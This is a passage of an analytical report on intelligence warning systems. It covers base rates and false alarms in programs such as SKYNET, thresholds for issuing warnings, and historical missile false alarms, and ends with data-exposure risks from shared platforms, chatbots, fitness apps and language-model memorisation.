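Ball's related objection is that the couriers may have stood out for having connections. They came from a known cluster whose members were linked, while a random draw of 100,000 people breaks up most friendships and families. This would matter if the researchers calculated social features within the sample, but not if they used each phone's complete call records, which would still include those links. Ball also expects the program to overlook any terrorist who behaves differently from the seven. He was milder in comments to SC Magazine, where he called random forests a good method and criticized only the training data and the validation.

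The best-known objection is the case of Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The program gave his phone the highest score of any that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, and a slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received tapes from him, so his travel and contacts could easily look like a courier's. The false label may not have come from the program, because the slide also shows a watch-list number, which suggests the government had listed him earlier.

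Whether Zaidan counts as a false alarm depends on what the program was meant to find. It was wrong if it was meant to find members of al-Qaeda, but right if it was meant to find people whose movements might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders, even though he moved that way because of his work as a journalist. A system that learns from travel and contacts will keep flagging reporters, aid workers and relatives. More training data of the same kind won't help unless it includes phones labelled as belonging to such people.

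In SKYNET's defence, the slides describe an experiment in ranking leads and present the results as preliminary. The ranking clearly did better than chance. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning that the NSA had them under surveillance, while a random 500 would be expected to include 0.64. The top 100 included six, 46 times as many as expected by chance.

What it found is less clear. The random figure implies that about one active phone in 780 was already under surveillance, far too many for all of them to belong to couriers for al-Qaeda's leadership. The Intercept reports that the visible part of the list includes alleged Taliban members, people from Pakistan's own intelligence service and someone described only as "Sikh Extremist". The extra training phones came from intelligence reports and had "interesting" travel patterns, so analysts may already have been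 watching some of them. The slides do not mention removing the training phones before counting the 21. The other 479 phones could have belonged to undiscovered couriers or ordinary travellers.

The slides don't show that the United States killed anyone based on the program's output. A second presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) documents lists the courier models as one of more than a dozen kinds of analysis, and describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises the travel reports. A courier is also more useful as a lead than as a target. Grothoff and Porup themselves estimate that drones had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, so the government was evidently not striking everyone on a list of 99,000.

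It is still unclear how much the scores counted in targeting decisions. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* says such analysis was much more likely to be one source among several than the only basis for choosing targets, but adds that nobody can know how much it mattered unless the government is more open. The evidence supports saying that SKYNET was poorly tested and would be expected to raise many false alarms, but not the claim in Grothoff and Porup's title.

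In the same article, George Danezis, a security researcher at University College London, pointed out that the calculation changes if the NSA applied the program only to people it already had reason to suspect, such as the contacts of known suspects' contacts. Suppose that group has 10,000 phones, of which 50 belong to couriers. The first random forest would find 25 couriers and, at its false alarm rate of 0.18%, raise about 18 false alarms, for a precision of 58%. But the researchers measured that rate on random phones. Contacts of suspects live in the same places and travel the same roads as the suspects, so their false alarm rate is probably higher. If it were 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms and precision would drop to just under 5%.

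### More people and more data

The number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of harmless people a system scores. If the NSA had added another 55 million phones from a region without couriers, it would have doubled the false alarms without finding any more couriers. Adding more data about each person can have a much larger effect.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, models a system that compares each person with 1,000 suspicious attributes, such as having been at a certain place or made a certain kind of payment. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one, and the system flags anyone with at least 15 matches. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005¹⁵, or about 3 in 10³⁵, which sounds as if a false alert could never happen. But any 15 of the 1,000 will do. An innocent person has an average of 1,000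 × 0.005 = 5 chance matches, and the number of matches closely follows the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of 15 or more is

1 − Σ e⁻⁵ 5ʲ / *j*!, summed from *j* = 0 to 14

which is about 0.000226. In a city of a million innocent people, the system will flag about 226 of them.

The table applies the same formula to larger collections of data while keeping the threshold at 15 matches.

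| Attributes per person | Average chance matches | False alerts per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 226 |
| 1,500 | 7.5 | about 10,300 |
| 2,000 | 10 | about 83,500 |
| 3,000 | 15 | about 534,000 |

Doubling the data multiplies the false alerts by about 370. If an agency keeps adding feeds without changing its rule, a manageable list of alerts can therefore suddenly become useless.

With 2,000 attributes, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 24 reduces false alerts to about 120 per million in the same model, so Pollanen's further conclusion that no threshold can prevent failure beyond a critical scale is too strong. The system will then miss real targets with fewer than 24 matches. The higher threshold loses few targets if they match twice as many attributes when the data doubles, but many if the new data is irrelevant to them. Pollanen's main results cover only innocent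 people, so they don't show how many targets would be missed. Pollanen also counts a system as failing once it is likely to flag a single innocent person, a stricter standard than a staff able to check 226 leads would need.

The calculation assumes that one match does not make another more likely, which is rarely true of real people. Someone who lives beside a market that the system treats as suspicious will match many location attributes at once. The average can stay at five matches while far more people have 15, so the figure of 226 is probably too low for such data. Pollanen estimates that 10,000 location cells in a city could behave like only about 64 independent ones, but calls the method a rough approximation.

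The model also assumes that people trigger false alerts independently of one another. A festival that brings thousands of people to the same place would violate this assumption. If each person's chance of triggering a false alert stayed the same, the average number of false alerts would not change, but they would arrive in bursts, perhaps when the staff were busiest.

People whom a system watches more closely will trigger more false alerts. In one of Pollanen's examples, two neighbourhoods each have 100,000 innocent residents, and the system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches three or more. Residents have a 0.5% chance of matching each attribute in the first neighbourhood and a 2% chance in the second, which is under heavier surveillance. The expected number of false alerts is about 1,400 in the first and 32,300 in the second, so a fourfold difference in the chance of a match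 produces about 23 times as many false alerts. A single false alarm rate for the whole city would hide this, so testers should report the rate by area and occupation where they can.

Pollanen has not tested the predictions on an operational surveillance system, and they can't give an error rate for SKYNET because its random forest does not simply count matches. They are most useful as a warning to recheck the false alarm rate whenever someone adds a data source.

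### Getting to a list that people can check

A second test can raise precision a great deal. Take the better SKYNET program's 50 true and 4,400 false alarms, and suppose that analysts check each phone against an independent source that misses 10% of couriers and wrongly confirms 2% of other people. That leaves 45 couriers and 88 false alarms, so precision rises from 1.1% to 34%. The two tests together miss 55 of the 100 couriers, compared with 50 for the program alone.

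The gain depends on the second test making different mistakes from the first. If it also relies on travel and contacts, it may also flag half of the people the first test wrongly flagged, including Zaidan. Together, the two tests would then flag 45 couriers and raise 2,200 false alarms, a precision of 2%. A tester should therefore measure the second test's false alarm rate on harmless people the first test has already flagged, because a rate measured on random people would make the combination seem much more precise than it is.

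Staff can also rank the cases and check as many as they have time for, starting at the top. If each phone takes an analyst two hours, 99,050 alarms would occupy more than 110 analysts for a year and 4,450 would occupy about five. The top 500 would take one analyst around seven months. The useful measure is then precision among the cases that analysts check. *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) does this for disease outbreaks, measuring how many of the five highest-ranked health zones each week go on to have an outbreak. It omits the measure for groups of fewer than ten zones, where precision in the top five would be little more informative than the base rate.

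A ranking can mislead because it always puts some cases at the top, even when none of them is a real threat. A search for couriers that lists the 500 highest-scoring phones would still list 500 in a country with no couriers. Staff need to record how many of the cases they check turn out to be real, and they need to be free to report that none did. They should also check a random sample of lower-ranked cases, because checking only the top ones doesn't reveal threats that the ranking missed.

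The easiest improvement is to report expected alarms as numbers of people. The NSA could have replaced "very low false alarm rates" on its slide with the estimate that, if 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the better program would flag about 50 couriers and 4,400 other people. It could have added that the number of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 2,200 to 8,700, and that the estimate of 50 couriers was based on seven phones. Giving the same figures for 10 and for 1,000 couriers would show how much the results depend on the base rate, which nobody knows.

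Some evidence suggests that counts help analysts. Mandel gave 43 intelligence analysts a set of probability problems, briefly taught them to draw the cases as a tree of whole numbers, and then gave them a comparable set. Their answers to the second set were closer to those given by Bayes' rule. Practice on the first set may explain part of the improvement, and the analysts took the second test immediately after the training. But in earlier experiments that Mandel reviews, people who had learned with counts still did as well after five weeks to three months, while those who had learned the formula forgot much of it.

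## Setting the threshold for a warning

A duty officer can't decide whether to act on an alarm from precision alone, which is the share of alarms that are true. A warning with a 2% chance of being right may still be worth raising if the attack would be disastrous and the response would take few resources.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the losses that a warning would have prevented. An office that warns can expect to pay (1 − *p*)*F*, and one that stays silent can expect to pay *pM*. It should warn when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

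*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a missed attack both depend on how people respond to the warning. Waking a brigade for nothing does little harm. A pre-emptive strike on a country that wasn't going to attack could do as much harm as the attack itself, which would put the threshold at 50% or more. An office therefore needs a separate threshold for each response.

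*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, describes three levels of conference call that American command posts used to escalate a missile warning. In 1979, duty officers held 78 calls at the lowest level about detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 1,544 routine ones. Only two events that year led to a call at the next level, which brought in senior commanders and allowed early steps to protect the forces. At the time of the report, nobody had ever convened the highest level, which included the president.

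### A year of warnings at 1%

The service in the earlier example makes a monthly forecast for each of 50 borders, and about six attacks occur per 600 forecasts. Suppose its forecasts are well calibrated and 200 of them are at 1% or higher, with an average of 2.5%. Of those 200, 20 are above 10%, with an average of 15%. The table compares two thresholds, counting each false alarm as one unit of harm and each miss as 99.

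| | Warn at 1% | Warn at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in a year | 200 | 20 |
| True warnings | 5 | 3 |
| False alarms | 195 | 17 |
| Missed attacks | 1 | 3 |
| Total cost | 294 | 314 |

The 1% rule gives a lower loss, and never warning at all would give a loss of 594. But the 1% rule produces nearly four false alarms a week, and the calculation assumes that people keep responding in the same way as false alarms accumulate.

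Commanders may become less likely to act on warnings after false alarms. Suppose each false alarm lowers the chance that they act on a later true warning by a tenth of a percentage point. With five true warnings still to come, that adds about 0.001 × 5 × 99, or 0.5 units, to the loss from every false alarm. This small drop in trust raises the threshold to about 1.5% and reverses the ranking of the two offices. The office that warns at 1% now loses roughly 390 units a year, compared with 320 for the one that warns at 10%.

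The historical evidence for this alarm fatigue is weaker than the arithmetic. After a false missile warning in 1979, the State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, quotes the remark, which is one official's impression. A weaker reaction can also mean that people have learned to recognize bad data. American fighters took off during the 1979 alarm but not during the next ones, in June 1980, when officers saw sooner that the data made no sense. To tell learning from fatigue, an office has to find out whether the same people still react to an alarm that looks real.

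### Counting one sign three times

The rule depends on an accurate probability of attack, and the false confirmation Grabo described can greatly inflate that probability. Suppose the chance of an attack this month is 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999. Three signs then appear, each ten times as common before an attack as in a quiet month. If the signs are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten three times, giving 1,000 to 999, or a probability of about 50%.

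If all three reports repeat one intercepted message, only the first adds evidence. The odds are then 10 to 999, a probability of 0.99%, just under the 1% threshold.

Signs observed separately can also depend on each other, because one harmless event may produce them all. Suppose each sign appears before 80% of attacks and in 8% of quiet months. In a quiet month, the first sign usually means an exercise, which tends to produce the others too, so each of them follows the first 60% of the time. Each additional sign then multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.6, or 1.33, instead of ten. The final probability of about 1.7% justifies a cheap precaution under the 1% rule, but is far below an even chance of war.

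### RYAN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, launched RYAN, a programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear first strike. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents and analyses files from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, which collaborated on the programme. In a letter of September 1984, published by the National Security Archive (2018), the KGB's chairman wrote that it was most important "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike".

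RYAN had both a computer model and a list of indicators. American intelligence later learned that the KGB's model held some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The programme's experts reportedly thought the Soviet Union was safe from a first strike at 60% and in critical danger below 40%. By 1984 the model gave 45%. This figure measured relative power, and could be read as a warning of attack only by assuming that the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead. It is unclear how much Soviet leaders relied on the model, and no evidence connects it to their war plans.

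An instruction sent to the KGB's London station in 1983 listed indicators for officers and agents to watch, including the stocks in blood banks and the movements of people who would decide on nuclear war. By 1986 the catalogue had 292 entries, some of them about activity around offices in Washington, including the White House parking lot. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them "in varying degrees". Schaefer and colleagues note that the services do not seem to have ranked or weighted the indicators, and that the files do not mention how many would have meant war. If each of the 226 had a 5% chance of appearing in a quiet month, about 11 would appear by chance in an average quiet month.

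Many of the indicators also shared causes. In autumn 1983, NATO flew 16,000 American troops to Europe for a series of exercises. In one, Able Archer 83, staff put on protective suits and practised a new format for orders to release nuclear weapons. The 1984 catalogue lists large troop transfers, protective equipment and changed communications as separate signs of an attack, although one series of exercises had produced all three. Historians disagree about how much Able Archer alarmed Soviet leaders, and no RYAN report from the month of the exercise has become public.

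Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them. Headquarters, "duly alarmed", then asked for more. The cost rule explains why an officer might do this. If he leaves out a sign and war comes, he has failed at his most important task, but a false report does him almost no harm. His threshold is therefore close to zero, regardless of what threshold would suit his country. If headquarters treats the reports as independent observations, it will count the effects of its own orders as evidence.

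This part of the story rests on Gordievsky's word. The Stasi files do show doubts about the programme, and that officers worked on it anyway. But the KGB's last chairman, Vadim Bakatin, remembered regular reports that a given country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days. The surviving monthly summaries, from 1986 to 1989, are also fairly sober, and the one on Able Archer 87 describes it as an exercise. Reporting may have been more alarming in 1983, or varied between stations.

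The people who ran RYAN saw some of its weaknesses. According to Wolf (1984), in *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem*, the KGB general Lev Shapkin warned against being deceived by the sheer number of Western measures and their indicators. He also saw that RYAN's list of indicators could miss a real attack, because about a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness and an attacker could skip many of the listed preparations. Shapkin wanted to keep only the indicators of preparations that an attacker could not skip.

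### The false missile warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Missile warning leaves minutes for a decision that RYAN's analysts could discuss for weeks. Three well-documented false alarms had quite different causes.

| Date | What the screens showed | Cause | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A mass Soviet missile attack | Test data in the live American computers | Other warning systems reported no launches |
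| 3 and 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty chip that altered outgoing messages | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles, one after another | Probably sunlight reflected from high clouds | Ground radar showed nothing unusual |

In 1979, simulated attack data reached the working computers of NORAD, the American and Canadian command that issues missile warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes this to a technician who loaded a training tape, but the National Security Archive calls the wrong-tape story a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had not reproduced the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the remedy,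 a separate $16 million test centre that kept test data away from the live system.

The check worked, but with little time to spare. Robert Gates, later the CIA's director, wrote in a memoir that the president's national security adviser was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other systems had detected no launches. By Gates's account, the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Documents published by the National Security Archive indicate that eight minutes after the warning appeared, NORAD had concluded that an attack was under way.

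The 1980 alarms came from the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. It constantly sent a test message formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. But the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, also received some satellite and radar data directly, and that data showed no missiles. The command posts were also seeing different numbers from one another, in no pattern that a real attack would produce. If they had all relied only on NORAD's messages, missiles on several screens would still have been evidence from a single source.

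Hart and Goldwater list the corrections. NORAD stopped using a blank attack warning as its test message and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Under most conditions, the bomber command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's message with the direct data before alerting the crews, instead of alerting them at any sign of an attack.

The 1983 false alarm came from a sensor's readings. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculate that a Soviet satellite, an American missile field and the sun were almost exactly in line that night. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight that looked like the glare of rocket engines. As different clouds reflected the light, the system reported one launch and then four more. The later reports seemed to confirm the first, but they came from the same satellite with the same view.

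The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellite system. Ground radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, and it showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The Soviet Union apparently added a satellite with a different viewing angle the next year, so that sunlight could not blind both at once. Petrov was right, but his reasoning would be risky as a general rule, because Soviet leaders feared at the time a surprise strike on their command posts, which might begin with only a few missiles.

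All three alarms were false, so they don't show how often the same crews would have missed a real attack. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether officers who had spotted erroneous data so well could have handled a real attack that began with erroneous data. Every extra check takes time, and a crew that has just dismissed one set of missiles as an error may be slow to believe the next.

### The SIM cards of 7 October

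Before Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza in 2023, Israeli intelligence detected several signs and explained them away. The Israeli military's inquiry dated the first to about 9 p.m. on 6 October, some nine and a half hours before the attack, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones, others were entering tunnels, and Hamas was preparing to fire rockets.

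Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the inquiry counted at least five signs. Officers found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that something similar had happened in earlier weeks, months or years. According to a Jerusalem Post timeline, intelligence officials spent part of that evening reassuring commanders that the SIM cards had been activated many times before.

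A separate inquiry by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, found that Hamas had gradually activated 45 SIM cards from the evening of 5 October. It also found that the agency had dismissed them because a similar number had been activated in the same period a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) had described far more cards than before, across a wider area. If that is right, the comparison with earlier cases was weaker than the officers thought. But the Shin Bet's figure is later and more exact, and it fits a joint statement with the army, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, that there had been dozens of cards, not 1,000.

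Earlier false alarms are good evidence, and analysts should include them in the calculation rather than treat them as a reason to stop calculating. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a large attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000, and that Hamas would certainly activate the cards before one but also does so on four quiet nights a year. Activation would then raise the probability of an attack that night to about 0.9%. The officers would be right that the night would very probably pass quietly, but the probability would be close to the threshold for action under a 1% rule. A second sign that is three times as common before attacks as on quiet nights, even when the cards are already on, would raise it to 2.7%.

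Explaining the five signs one at a time also hides how unusual they may be together. If each appears on ten quiet nights a year, all five might appear together on one quiet night a year, or on none. They might also appear together on all ten if Hamas regularly held exercises that produced every sign. An office needs to count the quiet nights on which all five appeared, and it can do so only if it keeps a record of signs that were not followed by an attack.

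Israel responded to the signs, but its response was far too small. The Shin Bet's chief briefed deputies at 4:30 a.m., and the agency sent a team south to prepare for a possible infiltration. Past false alarms may not have been the main reason Israel did so little. DW reports that the inquiry identified a key misconception, that Hamas did not want war. Officers who start from that belief will give an attack a very low probability even if no earlier alarm has misled them.

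### The "all clear" at Port Shuaiba

A lower threshold helps only if a sensor has detected something. On 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press article in The Straits Times, describes the Army's report on the attack. The soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced an "all clear", and they took off their protective gear. The drone hit about 20 minutes later. Radar had not detected it, and no alarm sounded.

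Neither this account nor CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports an AI failure. The case is relevant because an "all clear" is also a forecast and can be a miss. Keeping people in a bunker for another hour means some lost work, while releasing them too early can get them killed, so the probability of attack has to be very low before anyone lets them out.

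A quiet radar screen lowers the probability of an attack only to the extent that the radar can detect the threat. If the radar detects nine out of ten incoming missiles, a quiet screen cuts the odds of a missile attack to a tenth, but if it detects one low-flying drone in five, a quiet screen cuts the odds of a drone attack by only a fifth. The published accounts do not explain what the "all clear" was based on. The Army concluded that "every effort" had gone into preventing casualties. Soldiers disputed this, and some told CBS News that they had seen intelligence placing the site on an Iranian target list.

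### When the adversary knows the indicators

An indicator's past record is useful only while the adversary behaves as before. Take the sign that appears before 80% of attacks and in 8% of quiet months, and so multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. An adversary who learns that analysts rely on it can stage it in 40% of quiet months, which reduces the factor to two. He can also find a way to attack without it. If the sign then appears before only 8% of attacks and still appears in 8% of quiet months, the factor is one and the sign is worthless. The office's records will still show a factor of ten until enough new cases accumulate, which may take decades because attacks are rare.

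The activation of Hamas's SIM cards lost its value as a warning sign, whether or not Hamas intended to deceive. Israel Hayom describes the earlier activations as training exercises, but a deliberate series of false signals would have looked the same to an analyst. A model trained on data from those years would have learned, as the officers did, that activations were usually not a sign of an attack.

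Keeping the indicators secret helps for a while. The KGB sent officers in the field tasks derived from its list of RYAN indicators rather than the full list. According to Wolf, this was to protect the list and to avoid stock phrases in the reports. Gordievsky passed on the programme's instructions anyway. A better defence is to prefer signs that an attacker can neither skip nor cheaply fake, as Shapkin wanted. Moving fuel, ammunition and field hospitals to a border is expensive to stage every month, while switching on a few dozen phones costs almost nothing. The office can also compare each indicator's rate over the last year with its older rate. A sudden rise in quiet months might mean more exercises or an adversary's attempt to wear the analysts down, and either way the old factor no longer applies.

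### Reviewing a threshold

A review can begin by estimating how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm, though nobody knows exactly. If estimates range from 20 to 500 times as harmful, the threshold lies between 4.8% and 0.2%. A forecast of 10% then warrants a warning under every estimate and a forecast of 0.1% under none, so the staff need to debate only forecasts between 0.2% and 4.8%.

The next check is whether the forecasts are calibrated, because a wrong probability and a wrong threshold need different corrections. If each of 50 warnings has a 1% chance of being true, there is a 61% chance that all 50 will be false alarms, so that result is little evidence of a fault. If 200 warnings with an average probability of 2.5% all prove false, the forecasts are probably too high, because accurate forecasts would produce that result less than 1% of the time. Raising the threshold would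 then hide the error, because there would be fewer false alarms but the probabilities would still be too high.

Reviewers should examine decisions not to warn as carefully as alarms, because an office that never warns has a perfect record in a quiet year. The log therefore has to include cases that came close to the threshold, what happened afterwards, and how much notice a warning would have given. Unannounced drills can show whether people still respond to warnings. Some drills should combine a simulated attack with faulty data, the situation that worried Hart and Goldwater.

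The office should review the threshold on fixed dates and whenever the response to a warning changes or the adversary may have learned an indicator. Changing it right after a false alarm or a missed attack gives too much weight to one event. Hart and Goldwater also recommended keeping the job of judging whether an attack is under way separate from that of responding to it. For a threshold, this means that analysts estimate the probability of an attack, and the commander responsible for both false alarms and missed attacks judges how harmful each would be. An analyst who raises a forecast to be safe has already allowed for the harm of a missed attack, and the commander will count it again when setting the threshold.

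## Keeping training and operational data from getting out

An adversary can learn which signs the analysts watch by recruiting someone like Gordievsky, but may also find out from a shared database, a chatbot's history, a contractor's computer, a soldier's phone or the model itself. This is data exposure, which is different from evaluation leakage and from data poisoning, in which the adversary inserts data.

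### Who can open what on a shared platform

When each kind of data has its own program, a stolen password opens only one of them. A platform that joins the programs saves analysts time, but it would also let a thief with one password get data from all of them just as quickly.

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The drone and software maker Anduril built the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the system, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties,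 and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment. Chiulli complained of a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Executive Gov.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the problems. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, the Army's chief information officer, described the memo as part of the process for finding and reducing such risks. That is plausible for a prototype, and there is no public report that anyone stole data from it. But without a log, the Army would have had trouble telling whether a user had copied something he shouldn't have.

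By August 2026 the Army was scanning the code of every application and turning away vendors that could not meet its requirements, officials said in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically quarantined the application. These measures mostly concern the software, but Chiulli's first complaint was about what each user could see. The Army has since moved to expand the system. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) reports a contract of 30 September, worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, starting with the corps that commands soldiers across the Indo-Pacific.

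Access controls also lapse on older systems. The Department of War Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined Advana, a Pentagon data store that draws on 437 other systems. It found that 26 of 29 users with special privileges had forms that did not support their access. Fourteen of those forms belonged to contractors and listed expiry dates that had passed, the earliest in May 2019. Advana closes ordinary accounts after 180 days without use, but nobody periodically checked whether active users still needed the data.

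A bad form does not prove a leak, and the auditors noted that some of the contractors may still have needed their access. Pentagon managers answered that they review privileged users every month. They also said that more than 10,000 people can manage connections to Advana, too many to review them all. The auditors replied that they were asking only about users with security privileges, a far smaller group.

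### Chatbots, contractors and hosts

Staff can also leak data themselves. Someone who pastes a report into a public chatbot sends a copy to the company that runs it. The company may store the text, let its employees read it or, depending on the terms, train later models on it.

In the summer of 2025 the acting head of CISA, the American civilian agency for cyber defence, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT. TRT World's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploads sensitive files to public ChatGPT*, citing Politico, says the files were sensitive but not classified. CISA's monitoring raised several automatic alerts in August, and the Department of Homeland Security began a review of whether the upload had done any harm, but its conclusions are not public. Most of the department's employees could not open ChatGPT at the time, but the acting head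 had asked for permission to use it. A block that exempts senior staff does not cover the people most likely to hold sensitive files.

An AI provider can leak the data its customers send. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a civilian AI service that exposed private chats and business documents. A military unit that hires a cloud host or a labelling company takes the same kind of risk. Encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt an image before a person can label it or a model can learn from it.

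Banning chatbots without offering a substitute tempts people to use them on their own phones. The Pentagon offers GenAI.mil, which had 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that since 31 August it has included a version of ChatGPT for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. This keeps documents like the CISA ones on an approved service. It also collects many people's questions in one place, and a record of what officers ask about would itself be valuable to an adversary.

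### Running routes and map labels

In November 2017 the fitness company Strava published a "heat map" of the routes its users had run and cycled, describing the data as "aggregated and anonymized". In January 2018 an Australian analyst, Nathan Ruser, noticed that American bases stood out on it. Meyer (2018), in *How a Fitness Tracking App Exposed U.S. Military Secrets*, explains that a soldier's route disappears among thousands of others in a European city, but in a war zone hardly anyone except soldiers and aid workers wears a tracker. Removing users' names did not hide the bases because the sensitive information was the group's location.

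How much harm the map did is unclear. In RUSI's *Fitness tracking app gives away military base locations* (2018), Ewan Lawson called it serious but thought lives were perhaps at no more risk than the day before, since satellite images of such places were already on sale. But a map of routes adds to a satellite image by indicating where people go inside the fence. That August the Pentagon banned location features on official and private devices in operational areas, as Garamone reported in *New DoD Policy Prohibits GPS-Enabled Devices in Deployed Settings* (2018).

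The ban did not end the practice. *US bases, troops are once again being exposed by Strava* (Slayton, 2026) describes a Sky News investigation that found more than 1,300 Strava users logging workouts at American military sites in the Middle East. At Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan, the logged runs stopped in March and resumed in April, now clustered around the barracks. Iran struck the base's housing in July, killing three soldiers.

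The evidence shows only that the runs and the strike coincided, not that the runs guided the strike. Large bases have more runners and are also more attractive targets, so an overlap would appear even if Iran had never looked at Strava. Iran also had other sources, including Russian satellite imagery. The closest thing to official confirmation concerns phone location data that advertising companies buy and sell, not Strava data. *US troops are reportedly being targeted using location data, Pentagon says* (Satter, 2026) describes a letter in which Centcom wrote that it had received "multiple threat reports" of adversaries using such data to target or watch its personnel. Centcom gave no specific cases or casualty figures.

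### Combining harmless facts

A fact that is harmless alone can reveal a secret when combined with others. In March 2026, a French naval officer recorded a run on Strava that appeared as a jagged line in the middle of the Mediterranean. Le Monde compared the position with recent satellite imagery and identified the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle, according to Jalopnik's *Naval Officer Leaks Aircraft Carrier Location On Strava With Deck Runs*. France had announced that the ship was moving but not where it was. There is no known harm to the carrier.

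Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, did something similar with buildings. Vandermeersch (2026), in *How Online Maps Lay Bare the US Military Bases Targeted by Iran*, started from a Google Maps label for the headquarters at Camp Buehring in Kuwait. The flagpoles and layout in a photograph published by the US military confirmed the label. Another label marked the gym, and reviews of the gym showed when it was busiest. Iranian strikes destroyed both buildings. The experts Vandermeersch consulted thought such information could have helped Iran choose targets, but cautioned that Iran also had other intelligence.

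An office that checks documents one at a time will miss what they reveal together. Suppose it gives a contractor the coordinates of 400 training images, without the images or labels. If 60 of the coordinates fall on one ordinary-looking warehouse, the contractor has learned that somebody suspects the warehouse. The office has to review the whole list together with its earlier releases.

### What a model can give away

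A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. Training raises the probability that the model gives to the token that came next, and if a passage occurs often enough, the model may repeat it word for word. Small differences in the probability of each token compound over a long passage. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will reproduce a given run of 50 tokens in about 0.5% of tries, while a model that gives each one 0.99 will do so in about 60%.

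In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues measured how much of various books the models had memorised. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of reproducing the text for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, although most of the models had not memorised most of the books. The novel is an extreme case because people quote it all over the internet. The most likely military equivalent is a paragraph that staff paste into hundreds of reports, such as a standard description of a source.

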